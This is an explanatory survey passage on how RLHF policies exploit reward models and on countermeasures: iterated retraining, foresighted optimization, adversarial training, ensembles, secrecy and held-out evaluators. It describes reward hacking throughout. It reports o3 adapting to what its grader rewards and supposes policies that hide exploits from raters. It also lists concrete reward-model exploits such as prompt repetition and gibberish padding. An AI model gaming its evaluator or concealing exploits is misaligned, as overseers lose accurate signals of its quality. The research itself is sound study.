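A designer who cannot predict how a policy will exploit a reward model can wait until it does and then correct the reward model. People compare the trained policy's responses, the designer refits the reward model to their choices, and the policy trains again. In the three-response example, one round would probably fix the flaw. When 1/β is 4, padded nonsense makes up 85% of the policy's responses, so it would appear often in the new comparisons, and careful raters would prefer the correct answer.

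But training on the corrected reward model produces a different policy, which may exploit a different flaw. The theory of performative prediction describes where repeated retraining can settle, and under what conditions it does.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write *D*(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

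$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining does something simpler. It takes the data that the current model brought about and finds the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Retraining treats the data as fixed, but finding the optimal model requires knowing how the data would change with the model's parameters.

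Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, so Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data can serve as an example. The designer multiplies a behaviour by a weight *b*, and people exaggerate the behaviour more when *b* is larger. The stable weight was 0.68 and the optimal one 0.59. Refitting to the data that people produce under the current weight gives

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1 + b_t^2}$$

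A designer who starts at 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and gradually closes in on 0.68.

If people's ability to game has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the denominator becomes 1 + 9*b*². There is still a stable weight, at about 0.40, but a designer who starts at 1 never reaches it. The weight drops to 0.1, jumps to 0.92, drops to 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. This happens because a large weight causes so much gaming that the next fit gives the data little weight, which then reduces gaming so much that the data look reliable again.

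Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to the model. The distance between the data produced by two models must be at most a small multiple of the distance between their parameters. The error measure must also be smooth and strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. Each round of retraining then shrinks the gap to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

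Similar conditions guarantee that stable and optimal models are close together. Without those conditions, the two can be far apart. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* and look for methods that minimize the performative risk directly.

A low performative risk is not always desirable either. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a prediction about a biased coin shifts the coin's bias in the predicted direction. With suitable numbers, the stable model gives heads a 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model gives heads an 83% probability, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. The optimal model still has a lower squared error, because overstating the probability makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

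The same problem arises with reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, call repeated RLHF a version of strategic classification and apply both definitions to it. The optimal reward model is then the one that best predicts raters' choices among the responses a policy produces after training on it. Its predictions could be the most accurate because those responses are easy to compare, whether or not they are good.

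### Four rounds with simulated raters

Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem does not cover RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. Under the best-response formula, raising one response's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds by *e* to the power 0.001/β, which is about 22,000 with the β of 0.0001 that they used. They stopped training their policies after a fixed number of steps, so the policies probably changed less than this.

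Neural networks also lack the single clear minimum that the theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines stability by a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits networks better because different parameters can give the same predictions. Convergence still requires that the data shift only by a limited amount when the model's predictions change.

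Wolf and colleagues had no theorem to rely on, so they tested repeated retraining experimentally. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and the researchers treated its scores as true quality. In each of four rounds, this large model compared responses that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then refitted the small reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

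Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the base policy passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that divergence, whichever comparisons the researchers had kept. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round, or an equal sample from each round with the total held constant, gave smaller gains. The equal sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so much of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data.

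Keeping old comparisons can also prevent an old flaw from returning. In the three-response example, a corrected reward model that scores the nonsense at 0 leads to a policy that gives the correct answer 98% of the time. A batch of 1,000 new comparisons has only about a 7% chance of including any nonsense. A designer who fits the next reward model from scratch to that batch will probably have no evidence against nonsense, and the new model may overrate it as the original did. If so, the next policy would go back to writing it. Wolf and colleagues did not see a cycle like this, since training on only the latest comparisons still gave better policies than a single round of training.

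Restarting each round of policy training from the base policy was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round's parameters overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses had become much less varied, so training had few different ones to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

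A designer who corrects the reward model still has to deal with the gaming behavior the policy has already learned. Restarting the policy's training removes this behavior but also discards any real improvements.

These results come from small models and a program that labelled every comparison by the same standard. Human raters would disagree with one another and might not notice a new exploit.

### Retraining without new labels

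Fresh comparisons cost money, so researchers have looked for ways to refit the reward model with the ones they already have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weighting, a standard way to estimate results for one distribution from samples of another. If π₀ is the base policy and π the current one, a comparison between responses A and B counts with weight

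$$w = \frac{\pi(A)\,\pi(B)}{\pi_0(A)\,\pi_0(B)}$$

When two responses have each become twice as probable under the policy, the pair counts four times as much in retraining the reward model. This helps when the reward model is too simple to be accurate on all responses, because the fit then favours accuracy on the kinds of response the policy now writes.

The method refits the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the base policy, since the refitted reward model should be accurate near the latest policy. The table shows the share of responses that a larger reward model scored above the dataset's reference responses.

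| Policy and task | No refit | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The top row is an average of three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, refitting the reward model twice raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

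The weighting probably did not cause most of this improvement. In a separate run, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without refitting the reward model, raised it to 67.5%, and the full method with two refits reached 71.7%. Weakening the penalty in ordinary training did not work as well, so moving the reference point seems to do more than weaken the penalty.

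The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate the fit. With this power, a pair that has become a million times as probable counts at most 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed. Powers up to 30 times as large made the weights less equal but did not consistently improve or worsen the results.

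Reweighting comparisons cannot make up for judgements that raters never made. In the three-response example, about one in 1,000 comparisons from the base policy is between the nonsense and the correct answer. With 1/β at 4, that comparison would get a weight of about 245, so the correction would depend on a single rater's choice. If the dataset had no such comparison, reweighting could not make the correction.

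*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step, also without new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity and trains only a small part of it. Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a chat benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries. But the reward model is trained on pairs of responses that it scored highest and lowest itself. If the highest-scoring response is nonsense, each update strengthens the reward model's preference for nonsense. The policy's internal activity may contain useful information about quality, but this procedure cannot replace raters who catch the reward model's mistakes.

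### A weak signal under strong feedback

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers weak responses. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong ones. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. Watch time then depends partly on a video's quality, *f*\*, and partly on the platform's own prediction, *f*. If *a* is the strength of the quality signal and *b* the strength of the feedback, average watch time is

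$$a f^* + b f$$

The platform refits its predictions by least squares, with a penalty δ on the square of each prediction. Hardt shows that each round of retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

With a signal strength of 0.2, feedback of 1.5 and a penalty of 1, the new prediction is 0.1 times the quality plus 0.75 times the old prediction. Whatever the starting point, the distance to the end point shrinks by a quarter each round, so about 6% of it remains after ten rounds. The end point is 0.2/(1 + 1 − 1.5) = 0.4 times the quality, so retraining eventually ranks the videos correctly, even though the platform's influence on watch time was 7.5 times as strong as the signal.

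Without the penalty, deviations grow by half each round and the predictions become ever more extreme. A stable model still exists, but it equals −0.4 times the quality, so it ranks every video backwards. If the platform deployed it, bad videos would get the most prominence and therefore the most watch time, as the model predicted. A stable model can thus accurately predict the outcomes of its own deployment and still do the opposite of what the designer wants.

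Hardt's result would be encouraging for reward models, which mostly need to rank responses correctly. Multiplying every score by 0.4 has the same effect on the policy's best response as multiplying the KL penalty by 2.5. But the result's assumptions don't fit RLHF well.

In the video example, the prediction changes a given video's outcome. In RLHF, a new reward model changes which responses the policy writes, but a careful rater's opinion of a given response should stay the same. If it does, the feedback *b* is zero, and by Hardt's formula a single refit recovers the signal for every response, whatever mix the policy produces.

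This happens because the theorem assumes away the main difficulties of RLHF. It lets the reward model assign any score to any response, so learning about one response never distorts the score of another. It also assumes unlimited data in which every possible response keeps appearing. A designer with 1,000 comparisons will never see most responses, even though a language model gives each of them some probability.

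The reward model can still influence the labels themselves. Raters who read long answers all day may come to expect them, or a designer may use an AI judge trained on earlier reward scores. Hardt's result would apply if this influence were roughly linear and part of every judgement stayed independent of the reward model. R2M fails the second condition because its self-made training pairs have no independent part.

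The stable part may also reflect rater biases rather than true quality. If raters have always slightly preferred longer answers, that preference is as stable as their preference for correct ones, and retraining will preserve both.

Hardt also analyses language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model, about 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add a batch with the same mixture each round, about 77% of the error remains, assuming that the initial dataset is the size of one batch. Keeping the old data slows the recovery because those data contain the old model's errors. It helped Wolf and colleagues because an outside judge had labelled every comparison, so old comparisons were as accurate as new ones.

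### Who leads when both sides keep learning?

When a designer fixes a reward model and then trains a policy against it, the reward model leads and the policy follows. Frequent retraining can reverse these roles. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of play depends on how quickly each side adapts.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, getting past the current filter is nearly useless, and spammers need messages that will still get through after the filter has retrained on them. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create a shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

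The side that updates more slowly provably ends up as the leader if the gap in speed is large enough and both sides use suitable learning rules. In a logistic regression where people can change their features but not their labels, both sides are better off when the people being classified lead.

Refitting a logistic regression with a constant term makes its average predicted probability equal to the average label. If gaming doesn't change the labels, it can't raise that average. This suggests that people as a group have less reason to game when they expect a refit, which gives the decision-maker more informative data.

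STA-RLHF, a 2024 method by Makar-Limanov and colleagues, applies this order to language models. The policy leads, and the reward model follows by refitting to the policy's responses. This order would suit a loop that refits the reward model almost fully between small changes to the policy.

Ordinary policy training scores each response with the current reward model and immediately adjusts the policy. Unlike spammers, who might look ahead, it does not account for how the response will affect the next reward model.

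### The missing term in the gradient

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what that omission costs. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ\*(θ) the parameters of the reward model after refitting to that policy's responses. Let *J* be the average score minus the KL penalty. A policy that leads would maximize *J*(θ, φ\*(θ)), and the gradient of this objective has two parts:

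$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering}}$$

Ordinary training uses the standard term. The steering term measures how a change in the policy would affect the policy's scores by changing the next reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the steering term can cause what they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects some of those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other responses that few comparisons cover, and the cycle repeats.

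Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the score. If the designer fits the reward model to numerical labels by squared error, and *U* is true quality, the corrected score is

$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2$$

The last factor measures how much one training step on a response would change that response's score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones.

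The formula contains *U*, which the designer doesn't know. If γ times the last factor equals 1, the corrected score equals the true quality. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from the change in score between two successive reward models. If the latest update lowered a response's score, the correction lowers it further. This version needs no labels beyond those used for retraining.

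The derivation assumes a strongly convex error measure. In a small network, this assumption failed at all 81 points checked, but the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated from the full formula.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. It wrote eight short responses to each of 500 prompts, and training made the highest-scoring response to each prompt more probable. Retraining changed only the reward model's final layer. After training, another AI model compared how the policies answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

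| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% figure overstates what a designer could expect. This version used the source of true preferences to evaluate all eight responses before choosing one, whereas standard training used it only to label the response already chosen. Part of the gain must come from this extra information.

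The definition of true quality is also odd. The preferences came from a frozen copy of the same Llama model, with the response it assigned a higher probability counted as better. Correcting scores towards that standard pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The comparisons did not include a policy trained with such a penalty, so they can't separate the benefit of foresight from the benefit of staying close to the base policy.

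The lookahead version is the fairer test because it had no additional access to the preferences. Its lead was small, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each policy also came from a single training run.

### Is it safe for a policy to steer its evaluator?

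A policy that anticipates retraining optimizes its score under the next reward model, and that score may not reflect true quality. Whether this is dangerous depends mainly on the labels.

Suppose raters give each response a numerical label, and the designer refits the reward model by squared error to the current policy's responses alone. If the reward model includes an unpenalized constant *c*, the best fit requires the derivative of the average squared error with respect to *c* to be zero, which gives

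$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{label}(y)]$$

The average score after refitting equals the average label, however crude the reward model is otherwise. A policy that maximizes the refitted score minus the KL penalty therefore maximizes the average label minus the same penalty. If the labels equal true quality, this is what the designer wants, and steering the retraining is safer than ignoring its effect. The match is less exact when people only compare pairs of outputs, because comparisons do not fix an absolute level of quality.

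Retraining does not remove raters' errors. Suppose a cautious correct answer has a true quality of 1 but raters give it 0.8, while a confident wrong answer has a quality of 0 and gets 0.9. The steering policy chooses the confident wrong answer. Retraining reinforces this choice, because the new reward model correctly predicts the raters' score of 0.9. Foresight gives the policy a reason to avoid exploiting the reward model's errors in predicting ratings, but not the raters' own errors about quality.

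The exact steering term is also less protective than FPO, so much of the method's safety comes from the approximation. Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overestimating them. FPO considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score, and this change is always towards the label.

A policy might also learn to steer without any added term. Højmark and colleagues found that late versions of o3 changed their behaviour after learning what their grader rewards. A policy that knew its responses would become training data could, in principle, use an exploit only where raters were unlikely to see it. Retraining would then leave the exploit uncorrected. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

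### Why one loop improved and another collapsed

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining improved policies, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could leave them stuck at low quality. Differences between the set-ups explain much of the disagreement. The last three rows of the table come from a small simulation by Gauthier and colleagues in which the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space and true quality peaks at a single point.

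| Experiment | Reward model | Data kept | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 70 million parameters | All | Restarts each round | Improved, then levelled off |
| Wolf and colleagues | 70 million parameters | Equal sample from each round | Continues | No recovery |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Two layers of 32 units | Latest 50 | Continues | Stayed far from the peak |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Two layers of 256 units | Latest 50 | Continues | Collapse largely gone |
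| Gauthier and colleagues | Two layers of 32 units | All | Continues | Came close to the peak |

A reward model that lacks the capacity to represent true quality will always make some errors, so retraining it to lower the score of the latest exploit may wrongly raise the scores of other outputs. With enough capacity, it can correct the exploit's score without changing the others.

Keeping all the data has a similar effect, because the retrained reward model must then fit the old corrections as well as the latest ones. Keeping the latest 500 samples instead of 50 did not reliably prevent collapse in the simulation. A designer who discards old comparisons to save computing time may therefore lose much of the benefit of retraining.

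In the Llama experiment, only the reward model's last layer could change, and each prompt supplied one new comparison, which the training procedure used once. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, updated the whole reward model and collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions a round. FPO's advantage over standard training might therefore shrink with a larger reward model and a full history of comparisons, but Gauthier and colleagues tested those changes only in the simulation.

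Wolf and colleagues' experiments and Gauthier and colleagues' simulation took their labels from the same standard they used to measure success, so an exploit could fool the reward model but never the labeller. Some exploits will also fool human raters, and a larger reward model with a longer history would then learn the raters' mistakes more accurately.

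## Do adversarial training, ensembles or secrecy make a reward model harder to game?

Retraining the reward model corrects an exploit only after a policy has learned to use it. A designer could instead look for exploits and correct them before any policy trains against the model. The designer could also combine several reward models, hide the scoring rule or add randomness to it.

### Attacking a reward model on purpose

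A reward model's own scores can't reveal which responses it overrates. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get around this by using a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model called the generator to write responses that the first reward model scores highly and the second scores low. For a response *y*, the generator earns

$$\begin{cases} r_1(y) - k\,r_2(y) & \text{if } r_1(y) > T \\ r_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

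Here *r*₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and *r*₂ is the score from the second one. *T* is the average *r*₁ of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The constant *C* ensures that a response whose *r*₁ is below *T* always gets a lower reward than one whose *r*₁ is above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of *k* from 8 to 12, so lowering the second score increases the generator's reward far more than raising the first.

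The researchers then kept only the responses that scored above *T* and caused disagreement at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each one became the rejected half of a new preference pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score became the preferred half. Nobody had to label these pairs. They added about 1,000 of them to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

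Before this retraining, the attack worked well even on leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the generator's response was the worse one in 100% of the samples for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to responses without punctuation.

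Policies trained against the corrected reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. As with PAR's bounded rewards, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the generator's responses were too similar.

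### What the failure of one attack implies

The same experiments show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a reward model is robust. Bukharin and colleagues also tried two older methods, one that replaces words with synonyms and one that rewrites a response in another style, such as Shakespearean English. They counted an attack as a strict success when the reward model scored the response above average but a larger reward model, used as a proxy for true quality, scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. Neither older method had any strict successes, while Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of prompts.

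Attacks also transferred poorly between reward models. Some attacks made for other models worked weakly on the 27-billion-parameter model, but none transferred between the other two. Each reward model seems to have its own flaws, so removing them from one model reveals little about the flaws in the others.

Adv-RM can also miss exploits that both of its reward models share. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model scored a correct answer 1 and padded nonsense 3. Suppose *k* is 10 and the second reward model correctly scores the nonsense 0. The generator then earns 3 for the nonsense and −9 for the correct answer, so it learns to write nonsense. If the second reward model also scores the nonsense 3, the generator earns −27 for it and learns to avoid it. The attack then fails, even though a policy trained on either reward model could still find the exploit.

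### Two policies in search of disagreement

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, turn the search into a game between two policies, a leader and a follower. They attack preference models, which predict the probability that people prefer the first of two responses. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models compare the two responses, and the variance of their predictions measures disagreement. Training rewards the follower for raising this variance and the leader for lowering it, with a KL penalty on each policy.

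The leader has to adapt because a follower trained against a fixed leader may learn tricks that create disagreement without producing useful responses. On an instruction-following test, a follower trained against an adapting leader met every requirement in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed leader.

The choice of measure also matters. Formenti and colleagues found that the closeness of the models' average prediction to 50% predicted errors better than the variance did. But under the closeness measure, a follower could get the maximum reward by copying the leader's answer.

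The researchers used another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both to label the training data for the five preference models and as the "oracle" for judging which predictions were wrong. A reversal is a comparison where the five models' average prediction favours one response and the oracle favours the other. The researchers flagged comparisons whose variance would put them in the top tenth for untrained policies.

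| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged comparisons | About 10% | About 33% |
| Flagged comparisons that were reversals, as a share of all comparisons | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Reversals among flagged comparisons | About 44% | 30% |
| Reversals among all comparisons | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the number of flagged reversals per comparison generated. But human labels usually cost more than generated text, and flagged comparisons from the trained policies reveal fewer errors per label. With 1,000 labels, a designer would find about 300 errors in those comparisons, compared with about 340 in randomly chosen comparisons from the untrained policies and about 440 in flagged ones. The errors from the trained policies might still matter more, because they come from a search like the one that exploits a reward model. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the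 preference models on what they found, so the experiment doesn't show whether this is true.

The result is also limited by its use of DeepSeek as a synthetic oracle. A reversal means that small models, each trained on about 10,000 comparisons, failed to reproduce DeepSeek's choice. If DeepSeek favours padded answers and the preference models have learned to do the same, their agreement counts as correct.

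### Why agreement is not correctness

Both methods use disagreement to find errors. Earlier work used disagreement to prevent exploitation directly, by training the policy against an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares using the average of the models' scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance.

Suppose five reward models all score the correct answer 1, but some give the padded nonsense 3 and the rest give it 0. The table shows the nonsense's combined score under each rule, with the variance subtracted at full weight.

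| Models fooled | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.84 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging fails once two models overrate the nonsense, because its average score is then 1.2. Taking the lowest score works as long as one model is right, but a single mistaken model can cause a good response to be rejected. No rule for combining the scores helps when all five models make the same mistake.

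For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate one another's choices, so ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better.

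Even in those ensembles, the models shared flaws. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and those trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Training the models from different seeds can't remove a pattern they all learn from the same preference data.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that training against a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on true quality if the models' errors average out to zero. The reason is easy to see if each model's score is the true quality *u* plus a shared error *b* and an error *e*ᵢ of its own:

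$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y) = u(y) + b(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(y)$$

If the models' separate errors are independent, averaging five models cuts the typical size of those errors by more than half, and averaging 100 cuts it by 90%. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that all the models share. When β is 0.25, a shared error of 3 points multiplies a response's odds by about 160,000 in the best-response policy.

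Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality for these responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one for responses produced by Adv-RM (−0.70). Penalizing disagreement therefore adds noise to much of training, while searching for extreme disagreement uses the signal where it is reliable.

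### Hiding the rule from applicants

Hardt and colleagues rejected secrecy as a lasting way to stop applicants from gaming a classifier, because information about the classifier may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

Secrecy can also make the designer's rule less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the extra error when applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule instead of the actual rule. In the paper's model, the designer still chooses a rule that would work well if everyone knew it.

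In the earlier admissions example, scores range evenly from 0 to 100, applicants above 50 are qualified, and everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 20 points to get in. With a public cutoff of 70, the office makes no errors. Suppose the office keeps the cutoff secret and applicants believe it is 68. Those between 48 and 68 raise their scores only to 68, and those between 68 and 70 don't raise theirs at all. The office therefore rejects every qualified applicant who started below 70, a fifth of all applicants, even though only 2% of scores fall between the believed and real cutoffs. If applicants instead believe the cutoff is 72, only those between 50 and 52 are wrongly rejected, because they don't think they can reach it.

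Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants who estimate a hidden decision rule from examples of past decisions. They measured the "price of opacity", which is the increase in the rule's error when it is hidden rather than published. On artificial data with a bell-shaped distribution, this increase was about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few examples, and it levelled off at about 30 even though their estimates were by then nearly right. On 20,222 real loan requests with simulated responses, it fell from about 9 points to 4 as the number of examples grew to 4,096. Hiding the rule can also reduce error, because applicants' mistakes sometimes cancel out the designer's.

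A designer can also disclose only part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is sometimes the most accurate choice. For example, telling job candidates that an interview will cover lists and binary trees could help qualified candidates pass without giving unqualified ones enough information to do so.

Secrecy can also do harm when the designer keeps updating the rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, people can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The paper proves that, in the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each classifier relative to the one after it. If γ is 0.9, there are ten times as many mistakes. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number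 of starting points from which people can reach the same features.

### Adding randomness

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example where randomness makes a classifier more accurate. Half the applicants are unqualified and have a feature value of 1, and the other half are qualified and have a value of 2. Moving from 1 to 2 lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.5, and being accepted raises it by 1. If the designer accepts only applicants with a value of 2, everyone with a value of 1 moves there and accuracy is 50%. No deterministic rule does better. But if the designer also accepts a random half of those with a value of 1, moving no longer leaves an applicant better off, so everyone stays put and accuracy rises to 75%.

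The designer then has a reason to cheat, because nobody has moved and rejecting everyone with a value of 1 would make no errors. Applicants who expect this will start moving again. Noisy measurement avoids the problem. If a test shows half of the applicants with a value of 1 as having a 2, the designer can accept everyone who appears to have a 2 and get the same 75%, without promising to ignore what the test shows.

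*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies designers who draw each new classifier at random. It focuses on those who reveal the draw before people respond, because earlier work proved that hiding it can lead to avoidable errors at a constant rate. Random draws can reduce the number of mistakes over short periods, but over long ones they can't beat the known lower bound for rules chosen without randomness by more than a constant factor.

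These results give designers of reward models little reason to add randomness. Randomness helped Braverman and Garg's designer because an admission decision is yes or no, and a 50% chance of acceptance has a value between the two. A reward model can give an intermediate score directly. Training maximizes the average score, so adding zero-mean noise leaves the best response unchanged but makes training less steady. Similarly, scoring each response with one of five reward models drawn at random has the same best response as scoring it with their average.

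### What a policy learns from its scores

The exploits described so far did not require access to the reward model's parameters. A policy in training gets only scores, but outsiders use this kind of information to work out a hidden rule. Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward model after every 100,000 samples, which gave their policy about 24 times as many scores as the best-informed applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' study had examples. The policy's scores were also numerical, while the applicants learned only whether each person had been accepted.

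A designer could conceal more by giving the policy fewer scores, but the policy would then also learn less about quality. Secrecy may matter more for a policy that reasons about its grader. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour with documents about what its grader rewards, so keeping such descriptions out of the training data would remove one source of information, though the policy could still learn about the grader from its scores.

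### Keeping one evaluator out of training

A designer can withhold an evaluator's scores completely. A held-out evaluator is a second reward model, or a panel of people, whose judgements play no part in training the policy or in choosing between policies. A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues helps explain why it stays informative. Let *v* be any second score. If the policy reaches its best response to the training reward *r*, the average of *v* changes by

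$$\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(v,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

The fraction is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability, and the covariance is taken over the base policy's responses. If *v* is true quality plus an error, the covariance is the real gain plus an error term. The error term is zero if the evaluator's errors are uncorrelated with how much training favours a response. An inaccurate evaluator can therefore measure the average gain correctly, given enough samples. The training reward can't be used for this, because training favours the responses that this reward scores too highly.

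The formula also lets a designer use the base policy's responses to predict the change in true quality before training, but the prediction can be wrong if the sample misses rare exploits. In the three-response example with 1/β = 4, true quality falls by 0.36. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no padded nonsense, in which case the designer would predict a gain of about 0.48. The designer therefore also needs to evaluate the trained policy's responses.

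Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early use of a held-out evaluator. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each part, and used one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate how much the policy gamed its reward model, because the two reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data and probably shared some errors.

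An AI judge with different training may still miss what people notice. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people judged the generator's response worse in 83% of cases, while Llama 405B did so in only 24%. Llama's figure was lower partly because the researchers counted its verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses.

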